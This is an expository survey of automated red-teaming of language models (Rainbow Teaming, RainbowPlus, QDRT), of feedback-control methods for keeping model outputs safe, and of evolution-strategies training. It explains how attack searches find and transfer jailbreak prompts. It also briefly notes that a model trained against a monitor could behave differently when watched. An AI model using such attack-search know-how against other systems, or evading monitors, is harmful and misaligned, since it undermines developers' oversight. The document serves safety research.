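A walking robot that has only its fastest gait is stuck if that gait depends on a leg that breaks. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used an early version of MAP-Elites to find alternative gaits for a six-legged robot. Their descriptors were the shares of time that each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values for each leg, the grid had $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits in simulation.

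They then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. A standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The robot tried gaits from its grid, using Bayesian optimization to choose each one. After a typical search of eight trials, which took about a minute, it walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. Without the grid, Bayesian optimization over the 36 numbers that define a gait found nothing that worked. The grid had reduced the problem to six dimensions and removed most of the useless gaits in advance.

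A developer testing a language model has a similar reason to want a repertoire. Nobody knows in advance which weakness a user will find, so a list of a hundred different failures is more useful than the worst one alone.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

A simple way to automate red-teaming is to use reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with a reward for each success. The attacks become more effective but also more alike, because the attacking model collapses onto the highest-scoring response, as Korbak and colleagues described. If one attack works 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the policy that maximizes reward uses only the first, although a developer would want to know about both.

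In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this narrowing at Microsoft. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that earned a reward of 1 if a classifier judged its attack successful and 0 otherwise. Between rounds, the target model was trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava represented each attack as a list of numbers and calculated the average distance between attacks with the same harmful aim.

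After 24 updates, the attackers in three runs kept 63, 61 and 63 per cent of their original spread, while their first-try success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the spread first grew, by as much as two thirds, and fell below 75 per cent of its original level only after ten to twelve updates, so a short test could have missed the narrowing. Tava also trained with a very light KL penalty, which did not prevent the loss of spread. An attacker that narrows in this way also trains the target poorly, because the target learns to resist only the attacks it meets.

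### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Nine of its twelve authors worked at Meta, and the others at University College London and Oxford. Several of them, including Mikayel Samvelyan, Minqi Jiang, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel, had worked on *open-endedness*, the study of systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a final goal. They had designed training environments that adapt to a learning agent's weaknesses, and had just used quality-diversity search to diagnose faults in groups of such agents.

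Samvelyan and colleagues build directly on MAP-Elites and cite their own work on groups of agents as the inspiration. They cite a 2022 paper by Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and others for the idea of using a language model to make the changed copies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) later included Rainbow Teaming among its methods for making agents robust.

Their grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. They changed MAP-Elites in three ways to make it work on text. First, a language model rewrites a stored prompt, because random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense. Second, the algorithm chooses the destination cell before the rewriting, favoring cells whose current attack is weak, and gives the language model that cell's category and style as targets. The original algorithm makes a change first and then assigns the result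 to a cell. Third, another language model acts as judge. It compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the prompt already in the cell, and the algorithm keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful response.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that 92 per cent of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98 per cent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates describe the best prompt found for each cell, so they don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or only rewrote prompts within their own cells. Moving ideas between cells therefore helped, as it had for Mouret and Clune.

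The method also finds harmless mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that a small Llama model got wrong and a larger one got right, sorting them into a grid by topic, question word and length. One of the small model's wrong answers was that the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS Enterprise. Adapting earlier questions filled 97 per cent of the grid's cells, compared with 90 per cent for writing questions from scratch.

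### Attacks that carry over to other models

A prompt that works on one model may exploit a quirk of that model or a weakness that many models share. Samvelyan and colleagues tried each archive on four other models. Each prompt had four attempts, and a safety classifier from Meta called Llama Guard judged the responses. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model attacked in the search | On Llama 2 7B | On Llama 3 8B | On Mistral 7B | On Vicuna 7B | On GPT-4o |
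|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, prompts were about half as successful on a new model as on the one they evolved against. Prompts that beat the safer Llama models usually worked on the weaker ones too, but those evolved against Mistral hardly ever worked on Llama 2. A search against a weak model stops improving once it finds easy attacks, so it gives little information about a stronger one. The 66 per cent on GPT-4o shows that a company can't protect its model just by keeping the parameters private, since an attacker can develop prompts on an open model.

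### What fine-tuning fixed

The prompts in a filled grid can serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, filling one grid each time. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 grids and held back the 300 prompts in the other three for testing. The attack success rate on the held-back prompts fell from 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while the model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

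Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, and 39 per cent of the prompts in the new archive worked. This is a better estimate of the remaining risk than the result on the held-back prompts. Those prompts came from the same search against the same model as the training prompts, so they mostly tested resistance to familiar attacks. The second search could find other weaknesses, as an attacker could. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to lower the figure, but this would be a form of adversarial training, which offers no guarantee.

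Simpler defences can make a model less useful. An instruction that stressed safety reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 92 to 51 per cent, but the model then sometimes refused harmless questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)*, Meta's technical report on the next generation of Llama models, describes the same trade-off for filters. Screening both prompts and responses with a newer classifier, Llama Guard 3, removed 86 per cent of violations in English but doubled the number of harmless requests that went unanswered.

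### More prompts per cell and more attackers

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, so a grid of 100 cells yields at most 100 prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt whose score passes a threshold. Its judge gives each response a probability of being unsafe, because comparing each new prompt with all the others in its cell would take too long. Against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, RainbowPlus produced about 10,400 different prompts on average, with about as much variety in wording as Rainbow Teaming's 100.

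Both methods search for individual prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, which they revised in 2026, apply the idea to the training of attackers. Their method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. It divides the styles among four attackers, each a copy of the small language model GPT-2. An attacker receives a category $c$ and a style $s$, writes a prompt $x$, and earns the reward

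$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the target's response, $r(x,y)$ is the probability that it is unsafe, and the other two factors are the probabilities that the attack has the requested category and style. If an attack is 90 per cent likely to draw an unsafe response and certain to have the requested category, but only 10 per cent likely to have the requested style, its reward is 0.09. The attacker therefore can't earn a high reward by repeating one successful attack. Every 400 steps, QDRT reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets the ones it already uses most often.

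Wang and colleagues report gains of 25.97 per cent in QD-score and 27.63 per cent in coverage. These figures match the average improvement over their strongest rival, GFlowNets, on three target models. GFlowNets trains one attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which keeps some variety without a grid. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the last column:

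| Target and method | QD-score | Coverage | Average score of a filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GFlowNets | 80.2 | 74% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QDRT | 102.2 | 96% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GFlowNets | 77.0 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, QDRT | 93.9 | 98% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GFlowNets | 101.3 | 80% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, QDRT | 130.2 | 98% | 0.86 |

The average filled cell scored about the same under both methods, so nearly all of QDRT's gain came from reaching more cells. Its designers wanted this wider coverage, but it means the result depends heavily on how they defined the grid.

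### Who draws the grid

People choose the descriptors, so a full grid shows only that the search found something for every combination they thought of. Rainbow Teaming's grid holds single prompts, for example, so it has no cell for a failure that develops over a long conversation. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation, as do Dang and colleagues.

A full grid can also contain less variety than it seems to. Rainbow Teaming normally discards a rewritten prompt that is too similar to its parent. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned this filter off, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the search reused very similar prompts across many cells. Categories such as fraud and cybercrime overlap, so a prompt can move from one to the other with little change.

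An empty cell is just as hard to interpret. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may be empty because no solution of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. Empty cells therefore don't establish that a model is safe, since a better search might fill them. On Llama 3.1, for example, QDRT filled most of the cells that GFlowNets had left empty.

Cully and colleagues repeated their experiment with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63, and the robot still recovered, which suggests that the exact choice of descriptors may not matter much. But they could check each gait by measuring how fast the damaged robot walked. Red-teamers have no such outside test of whether their grid has captured the failures that matter, and Wang and colleagues leave comparing different grids to future work.

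Another reply is to let a program find the descriptors. Wang and colleagues say QDRT could use descriptors trained on human feedback, and cite a 2023 paper on quality diversity through human feedback that Clune and Lehman co-wrote. People would then judge examples instead of listing categories, which might reveal distinctions nobody had named. The descriptors would still depend on which examples those people saw.

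*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models (2026)* groups prompts into "species" by text similarity instead of using a grid, and a network of links between them determines which can reproduce together. Researchers don't have to list the categories in advance, but text similarity is an imperfect guide. Wang and colleagues argue that two prompts can use very different words for the same trick, which is why they introduced named categories and styles.

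### When the judge is wrong

The search keeps the prompts that the judge scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version of Rainbow Teaming that used Llama Guard's score in place of pairwise comparisons. Its success rate went up when measured by Llama Guard and down when measured by GPT-4, which they describe as a sign of reward hacking. Once a prompt had the maximum score, no other prompt could score higher, so the search stopped improving it.

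RainbowPlus and QDRT both went back to using scores. In RainbowPlus, Dang and colleagues used a small version of Llama Guard 3 during the search and a larger version to grade the results, but the larger version may make the same mistakes. In QDRT, Wang and colleagues used one classifier for both the reward and the final score. They had a different model relabel the attack styles, and QDRT stayed ahead, but they kept the original harm scores. Their check therefore supports the claim that the attacks are varied more than the claim that they work.

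Random errors do harm too, because the optimizer's curse applies in every cell. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4 per cent of safe English responses in Meta's tests. Suppose the search tries 20 prompts in one cell and the target answers all of them safely. At that error rate, if the errors are independent, the classifier has a $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or 56 per cent, chance of flagging at least one response, which would put its prompt into the grid as a success. Scoring the stored prompts again with fresh responses would remove most of these false alarms, but not the systematic errors.

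Judges also disagree about what counts as harmful. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. Llama Guard counted 66 successes, whereas the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. In their cybersecurity tests, an automatic judge rated every stored prompt a success, but human experts accepted 80 to 94 per cent. People are an imperfect standard too, since the four annotators in another test agreed with each other only 83 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4.

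### Comparing models and methods

Developers want to use these searches to compare models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations (2026)* runs MAP-Elites against successive versions of Google's Gemma and uses the same judge throughout. This makes the scores consistent, but a success rate still depends on the search as well as the model.

Dang and colleagues reran Rainbow Teaming on Gemma 2 9B, starting from six different data sets, and at most 14 per cent of its prompts worked. A version of RainbowPlus that, like Rainbow Teaming, reported one prompt per cell reached between 66 and 91 per cent on the same model. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought Gemma fairly safe. The rerun was also much less successful than the original Rainbow Teaming experiments, though those tested different models. It rewrote prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model instead of a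 70-billion-parameter one and ran half as many rounds.

Averages over several target models can also hide large differences between them. On HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1 per cent of requests across 12 models, compared with 77.2 per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo, which isn't based on quality-diversity search. Almost all of this lead comes from Llama 2, where RainbowPlus succeeded on 79.0 per cent of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 36.3 per cent. Without Llama 2, the averages are 81.3 and 80.9 per cent.

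RainbowPlus took about an hour and a half on a single graphics processor, while AutoDAN-Turbo took more than 13 hours. But on GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two closed models in the comparison, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6 per cent of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 20.5 per cent. A developer who used only RainbowPlus on this model would have missed more than two thirds of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes.

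## Feedback control applied to language models, 2023 to 2026

Red-teamers can't find all of a model's failures before its release. Engineers who can't test a machine in every situation usually add feedback, which corrects the machine while it runs. Since 2023, control theorists and machine learning researchers have tried this on language models, mostly by attaching a controller to a finished model instead of retraining it.

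### The parts of a feedback loop

In control engineering, the *state* of a system is the information needed to predict what it will do next. For a room with a thermostat, that is roughly the temperature. The thermometer supplies the *measurement*, and the *set point* is the temperature people want. A *disturbance* is anything besides the controller that changes the state, such as an open window.

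Suppose a room's set point is 20°C and it is 0°C outside. Each hour, the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and a *proportional* controller adds one degree for every degree the room is below the set point. The room settles at about 18.2°C, because the controller would add no heat at 20°C. Doubling the controller's response raises this to about 19.0°C. An integral term, like the one in the multiplier methods for constrained reinforcement learning, keeps increasing the heat until the room reaches 20°C.

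Besides stability, which keeps errors bounded, control theorists study whether a system is *controllable*, meaning that some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. A room with a heater but no cooling is not controllable, because the controller cannot lower the temperature in a heatwave.

### Keeping a system inside a safe region

Often engineers care less about reaching a set point than about avoiding certain states. They can describe the safe states with a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. It is a *control barrier function* if, in every safe state, some available input satisfies

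$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

for a positive constant $\alpha$. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right.) The system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. As *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) explains, engineers use this condition in a *safety filter*, which changes the ordinary controller's command as little as possible and only when the command would break the condition.

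Take a fish tank whose water must stay below 30°C, so $h = 30 - x$. If the heater warms the water at $u$ degrees an hour and $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition becomes

$$u \le 0.5\,(30 - x)$$

At 20°C the filter lets the water warm by up to 5 degrees an hour, at 28°C by only 1, and at 30°C not at all. If the ordinary controller always sets the heater to warm the water by 3 degrees an hour, the filter changes nothing until the water reaches 24°C. Above that, the filter reduces the heating, so the temperature approaches 30°C without passing it.

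The guarantee depends on how accurately the engineer has modeled the tank. If the model leaves out sunlight that adds half a degree an hour, the water passes the limit and settles at 31°C, provided the equipment can cool as well as heat. If the equipment can only heat, the filter can at most switch it off, and the water keeps warming.

A system can look safe when failure is already unavoidable. A car at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from a wall it will crash even if the driver brakes immediately. *Reachability analysis* computes the set of all such states, called the *backward reachable tube*, so that a controller can act before the system enters it.

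### The case for more control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research needs the mathematics of control theory. Much of the field's evidence comes from observing particular AI models, which makes results hard to generalize and methods hard to compare. Control theory would add explicit models of a system, proofs of stability, and limits on what can go wrong when those models are partly mistaken.

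Perrier also complains that researchers rarely check how safety measures interact. Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to regulation. A controller at one layer would guarantee certain bounds that the designer of the next layer could rely on. Without such bounds, a careless change to the training data can undermine a sophisticated output filter.

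The *guaranteed safe AI* programme, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out in 2024, requires stronger assurances. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model would include the physics of the grid, and the specification might limit the load on every line.

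Perrier sees stochastic control, which describes uncertainty with probabilities, as a complement to such guarantees. This approach aims to keep a system safe with high probability, which Perrier considers more practical for systems as random as language models.

### Perrier's toy model

To show how two layers could fit together, Perrier models training and behaviour with two equations:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t$$

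Here $w$ is the list of the model's parameters, $u$ is the update that the training algorithm applies, and $\xi$ is noise from training on small random batches. The second equation gives a safety score $y$, such as toxicity, as a sum of the parameters with known weights $c$, plus noise $v$. The controller moves the parameters towards a target $w^*$ while keeping its updates small.

Control theorists can solve this problem exactly. With one parameter and equal penalties on the squared gap and the squared update, the best controller removes 62 per cent of the remaining gap at every step. If the controller receives only the score, it first estimates the parameters with a *Kalman filter*, the standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements.

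Perrier offers this as the simplest illustration, not as a description of a real language model. The first equation is still close to how training works, since a training step subtracts an update from the parameters. But engineers don't know $w^*$, the parameters that would make a model safe. If they did, they could set the parameters to those values directly and would need no controller.

The second equation is much further from reality. It implies that each parameter raises or lowers toxicity by a fixed amount, but in a real network the effect depends on the prompt and the other parameters. Engineers can calculate $c$ for small changes on a given set of prompts, but they have to recalculate it as the parameters change.

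A single score also gives too little information to estimate a model's parameters. Suppose there are two parameters and the score is their sum. The pairs (3, −1) and (1, 1) both score 2, and any update changes both scores equally, so later scores can't distinguish them either. Training noise accumulates in the difference between the two parameters, so the error of the estimate grows without limit. If noise affects every parameter, the steady filter in Perrier's solution exists only for a model with one parameter. In practice, developers can read every parameter exactly but can't tell from the parameters how the model will behave.

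### Prompts as control inputs

Much of the early work treated the prompt as the input and the generated text as the output. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text will almost certainly make the model produce that sentence within a limited number of steps.

That is too much to check, so later researchers tested samples. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called $k$–$\epsilon$ controllability. Researchers collect pairs of a starting text and a desired output, and search for a prompt of at most $k$ tokens that makes the model produce the output from the starting text. A model is $k$–$\epsilon$ controllable if the share of pairs with no such prompt is at most $\epsilon$. If a search with up to ten tokens succeeds for 950 of 1,000 pairs, then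 $\epsilon$ for that sample is at most 0.05. It may be lower, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Searches can't try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ prompts of just four tokens.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that adding four or fewer tokens to a prompt could turn some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one. So developers can't assume a harmful output is out of reach just because the model rarely produces it. The paper also gives a condition under which a single self-attention layer, where the network combines information from different tokens, can't produce a given output. This condition is harder to meet with longer prompts, so they let an attacker reach more outputs.

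*GenCtrl* (2026) tested current text and image models and found that they were rarely controllable on simple tasks. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a short prompt may force one surprising word in one context even when no available input reliably produces what the user wants from every starting point. The combination is unfortunate for safety, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a developer needs the model to obey every time.

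### Steering activations

A controller can also act on a network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. In *activation steering*, researchers average a layer's activations over texts with a desired property, then subtract the average over texts without it. Adding a multiple of this difference to the layer's activations pushes the model towards the property.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, showed that several popular steering methods have the form of a proportional controller, with layers in place of time and the difference between average activations as the error. These methods had not come from control theory, and the resemblance was noticed afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues then deliberately borrowed from control theory, adding an integral term to remove the remaining error and a derivative term to reduce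 overshoot.

The tests used prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. On Gemma2-2B, a classifier labelled 4.17 per cent of the original model's outputs toxic, compared with 0.68 per cent with the best proportional method and 0.51 per cent with all three terms. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.80, 1.21 and 0.72 per cent. Most of the improvement came from steering itself. The extra gain from adding the other two terms was no larger than the reported spread between runs on Gemma and only slightly larger on Llama. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 per cent on Llama.

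Nguyen and colleagues call their design closed-loop, but it uses feedback mainly while computing the steering directions from averages over training prompts. In the toxicity tests, the model then receives the same precomputed corrections on every new prompt, whatever its activations are.

LiSeCo, a 2024 method by Emily Cheng and colleagues that Nosrati highlights in a survey, measures a model's activations as it writes. Before deployment, researchers train a probe at each layer to score an attribute such as toxicity from a weighted sum of the activations. If the score is outside the permitted range, LiSeCo makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the score back into range.

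Suppose the probe's weights are (3, 4), the activations are (2, 1) and the weighted sum may not exceed 5. The sum is currently 10, so it must fall by 5. The smallest correction runs along the probe's direction, and its size is the excess divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 5/5, or 1. It moves the activations to (1.4, 0.2), where the sum is exactly 5. This guarantees only the probe's score, so the text can still be toxic if the probe is wrong.

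### Barrier filters on text

Miyaoka and Inoue's *CBF-LLM* (2024) brought barrier functions to language models. It left Llama 3 unchanged and added a filter that uses a second network to score the text and intervenes in Llama 3's choice of tokens. Their later paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), stresses that the filter needs no fine-tuning, only a model that can evaluate the text.

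A barrier condition on text limits how far the safety score may fall with each token. Suppose the score is 0.5, zero is the edge of the safe region, and one token may lower the score by at most 40 per cent. The filter allows a token that lowers the score to 0.4 but blocks one that lowers it to 0.2, even though 0.2 is still safe. Miyaoka and Inoue reported that the approach reduced the number of interventions needed in their 2024 experiment.

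In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) modeled the network's layers as continuous time and applied the controller only to the first token. They proved that in this model almost any toxicity score can serve as a barrier function. But the system may still run along the edge of the safe region, where a small error would push it out.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, added a safety margin before the toxicity threshold. Their filter uses a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches the margin, and they proved that, under stated conditions, the system never crosses into it. They simulated a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, using a margin of 0.1. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.08 with the ordinary barrier filter and 0.34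 with theirs. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3 per cent of the runs with their filter entered the margin. The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, while the simulation updated it at intervals.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) points out that most barrier methods assume the safety constraint is known in advance, which is often unrealistic for language models. Its method learns the constraint from data, as a curved boundary in the space of the network's activations. This makes the method easier to apply, but any guarantee then applies only to the learned boundary.

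### Acting before the harmful words appear

Filters that check only the next token can intervene too late. *RBCBF* (2026) goes back to an earlier point in the response and corrects the model from there. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to predict the problem instead. Bansal had worked on reachability for robots, and their method, BRT-Align, applies it to text.

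BRT-Align takes the activations for the latest token at the network's twentieth layer as the state. An existing classifier for offensive language defines failure. Let $\ell(z)$ be 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive, so that failure means $\ell \le 0$. A small network learns to predict, from the current state $z_t$, the lowest value still to come:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t} \ell(z_\tau)$$

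If the prediction falls below a threshold, the method samples small changes to the activations and applies the one with the highest predicted $V$. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged.

On Llama2-7B, the monitor flagged 98 per cent of the responses that would turn out offensive, typically several tokens before the offensive words. It also flagged 25 per cent of the harmless ones. On one test set, about 14 per cent of the model's responses were offensive. At that rate, 1,000 responses would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones, so stopping the model at every alarm would mostly interrupt harmless text.

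Karnik and Bansal compared the steering with two other methods that treat a language model as a dynamical system. One of them, SAP, has Andreas Krause, a co-inventor of SafeOpt, among its authors. These are the shares of otherwise offensive responses that became inoffensive, in per cent:

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0 | 48.4 | 73.1 |
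| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 69.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 54.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 67.4 |

The classifier that defined failure for BRT-Align also scored these results, so the table may overstate the improvement people would see. The responses also became less relevant to their prompts. In one example, steering replaced a violent passage with a request that readers imagine themselves "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

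The method also lacks the guarantee of classical reachability, in which a backward reachable tube contains the states from which no control can prevent failure. Karnik and Bansal instead estimate what happens without control, which is enough for a warning but doesn't show that a correction will work.

### Why the guarantees don't transfer

Researchers have not agreed on what a language model's state is. Perrier uses the parameters, Nosrati and colleagues the text so far, and Nguyen and colleagues the activations at each layer. Karnik and Bansal considered the network's stored record of all earlier tokens, which is exact but grows with every token, so they used the latest token's activations instead. Depending on this choice, "time" can mean training steps, tokens or layers. A proof that errors shrink from one layer to the next therefore doesn't imply that they shrink over a conversation.

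Engineers have the exact equations of a language model, which nobody has for an aircraft in turbulent air, but proofs still need a simpler model of the network because certificates have not scaled even to much smaller image classifiers. Nobody has shown that the available simpler models are accurate enough. Singh and colleagues list what their model leaves out, including separate layers, limited numerical precision and the random choice of tokens. Once a language model talks to a user or operates software, the user or software also becomes part of the system, and the guaranteed safe AI programme would need a world model that covers it.

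Specifying the set point is even harder, because no instrument measures harmlessness. Every method above relies on a classifier or a probe, so a controller can hold the score at its target while the text is still harmful, just as a thermostat next to a hot lamp can read 20°C in a cold room. Singh and colleagues show how to allow for a known error. If the filter's score is always within 0.04 of the intended classifier's, then keeping a margin of 0.1 on the filter's score guarantees a margin of at least 0.06 on the classifier's. Nobody knows a comparable limit for the difference between a classifier and human judgment.

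Unlike a room with a thermometer, a language model might also behave differently because someone is monitoring it. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to behave differently in the test environment, and training a language model against a monitor could likewise favour behaviour that the monitor misses. Perrier proposes to analyse deception with game theory and models of hidden information, but these methods require a description of what the language model can do and what it is trying to achieve.

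### The reply from robust and stochastic control

Perrier argues that control theory has long dealt with uncertain systems, in response to critics who consider language models too complex for it. Robust control tolerates errors in the mathematical model of a system, stochastic control handles random behaviour, and approximate methods run in real time on systems too complicated to optimize exactly. Even a rough mathematical model might give a useful estimate of risk.

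The reply is right about the field's history, but these methods need some description of the uncertainty. An engineer who knows that sunlight adds at most half a degree an hour can keep the water below 30°C by lowering the fish tank's limit to 29°C. Singh and colleagues derive a similar allowance for errors in their filter's correction, but it assumes that engineers know how large those errors can be. Stochastic control needs a probability distribution, but an attacker can choose prompts that are rare in it.

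A prediction from a simplified model that also holds for a real one would be evidence for the reply. In a precedent from outside safety, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe an analysis predicting that the internal representations of all the tokens in a text converge as a transformer gets deeper. They tested this by feeding GPT-2 XL's final activations back into its first layer. After four passes, every token of their test sentence had turned into "The".

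A comparable test for safety would start with a stated failure rate. If designers claim that at most 1 per cent of conversations will fail, about 300 randomly chosen conversations without a failure would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. People, or a classifier not used in the design, would have to judge the conversations. Red-teamers who know how the filter works should then attack it, because a random sample is weak evidence of how well it resists deliberate attacks.

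The controller should also beat simpler methods that use the same classifier. Developers could let the model finish, discard any response the classifier flags and draw another. If half the responses to a difficult prompt are flagged and the draws are independent, five attempts leave about 3 per cent of such prompts without an acceptable answer. Karnik and Bansal did not include this method among their baselines. Their monitor could still save computation by stopping bad responses early, especially when responses are long.

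## Evolution strategies as a way to train language models, 2017 to 2026

*Evolution strategies* change all of a language model's parameters using only random noise and a score, whereas most feedback controllers for language models don't change the parameters. Researchers long considered this hopeless for a network as large as a language model. In 2025, a team led by Cognizant AI Lab showed that it can work and claimed that it also leads to less reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Later comparisons support the finding that it can work but did not test the claim about reward hacking.

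### One update by hand

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel described evolution strategies in the 1970s. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues used them to train deep neural networks for games and simulated robots, with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning.

The algorithm makes $N$ copies of a model and adds different random noise to each. If $\theta$ is the list of parameters, copy $n$ has the parameters $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_n$, where $\varepsilon_n$ contains one random number per parameter and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Each copy does the task and receives a score $R_n$. The algorithm subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives $Z_n$, and then updates the original model:

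$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Take a model with two parameters, (1, 2), and three copies, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Copy | Noise | Parameters tested | Score | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | 0.7 | 1.22 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (1.05, 2.1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0.9, 2.0) | 0.3 | −1.22 |

The weighted noise adds up to (2.45, −1.22). Dividing by 3 and multiplying by 0.05 gives a step of (0.041, −0.020), so the new parameters are (1.041, 1.980). The model has moved towards the best copy and away from the worst. The algorithm discards the copies and repeats the process from the new parameters.

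Most of these studies compare evolution strategies with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO standardizes scores in the same way, but across several responses that a single model wrote to the same prompt. It then uses backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter affected each token, to make the better responses more likely. Evolution strategies save a lot of memory because they don't need backpropagation.

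### Why billions of parameters looked hopeless

In a space with billions of dimensions, a random step almost never points close to the desired direction. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) calculated how much of an evolution strategies update follows the slope of the reward when that slope is constant. With 30 randomly perturbed copies of a model with four billion parameters, the part that follows the slope accounts for at most about eight billionths of the update's squared length.

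Earlier theory and practice were just as discouraging. A 2019 analysis found that the difficulty of searching over parameters grows with the square of their number, so a model a thousand times larger would be a million times harder to train. Salimans and colleagues had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. Researchers who tried evolutionary methods on language models mostly tuned only a small part of the model, such as a last layer with 325 parameters.

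In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qwen-2.5-3B solved 10.0 per cent of the puzzles before tuning, 32.5 per cent after GRPO and 60.5 per cent after evolution strategies. Evolution strategies also scored highest on the other six models, using the same settings for all of them, even though Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings for each model separately.

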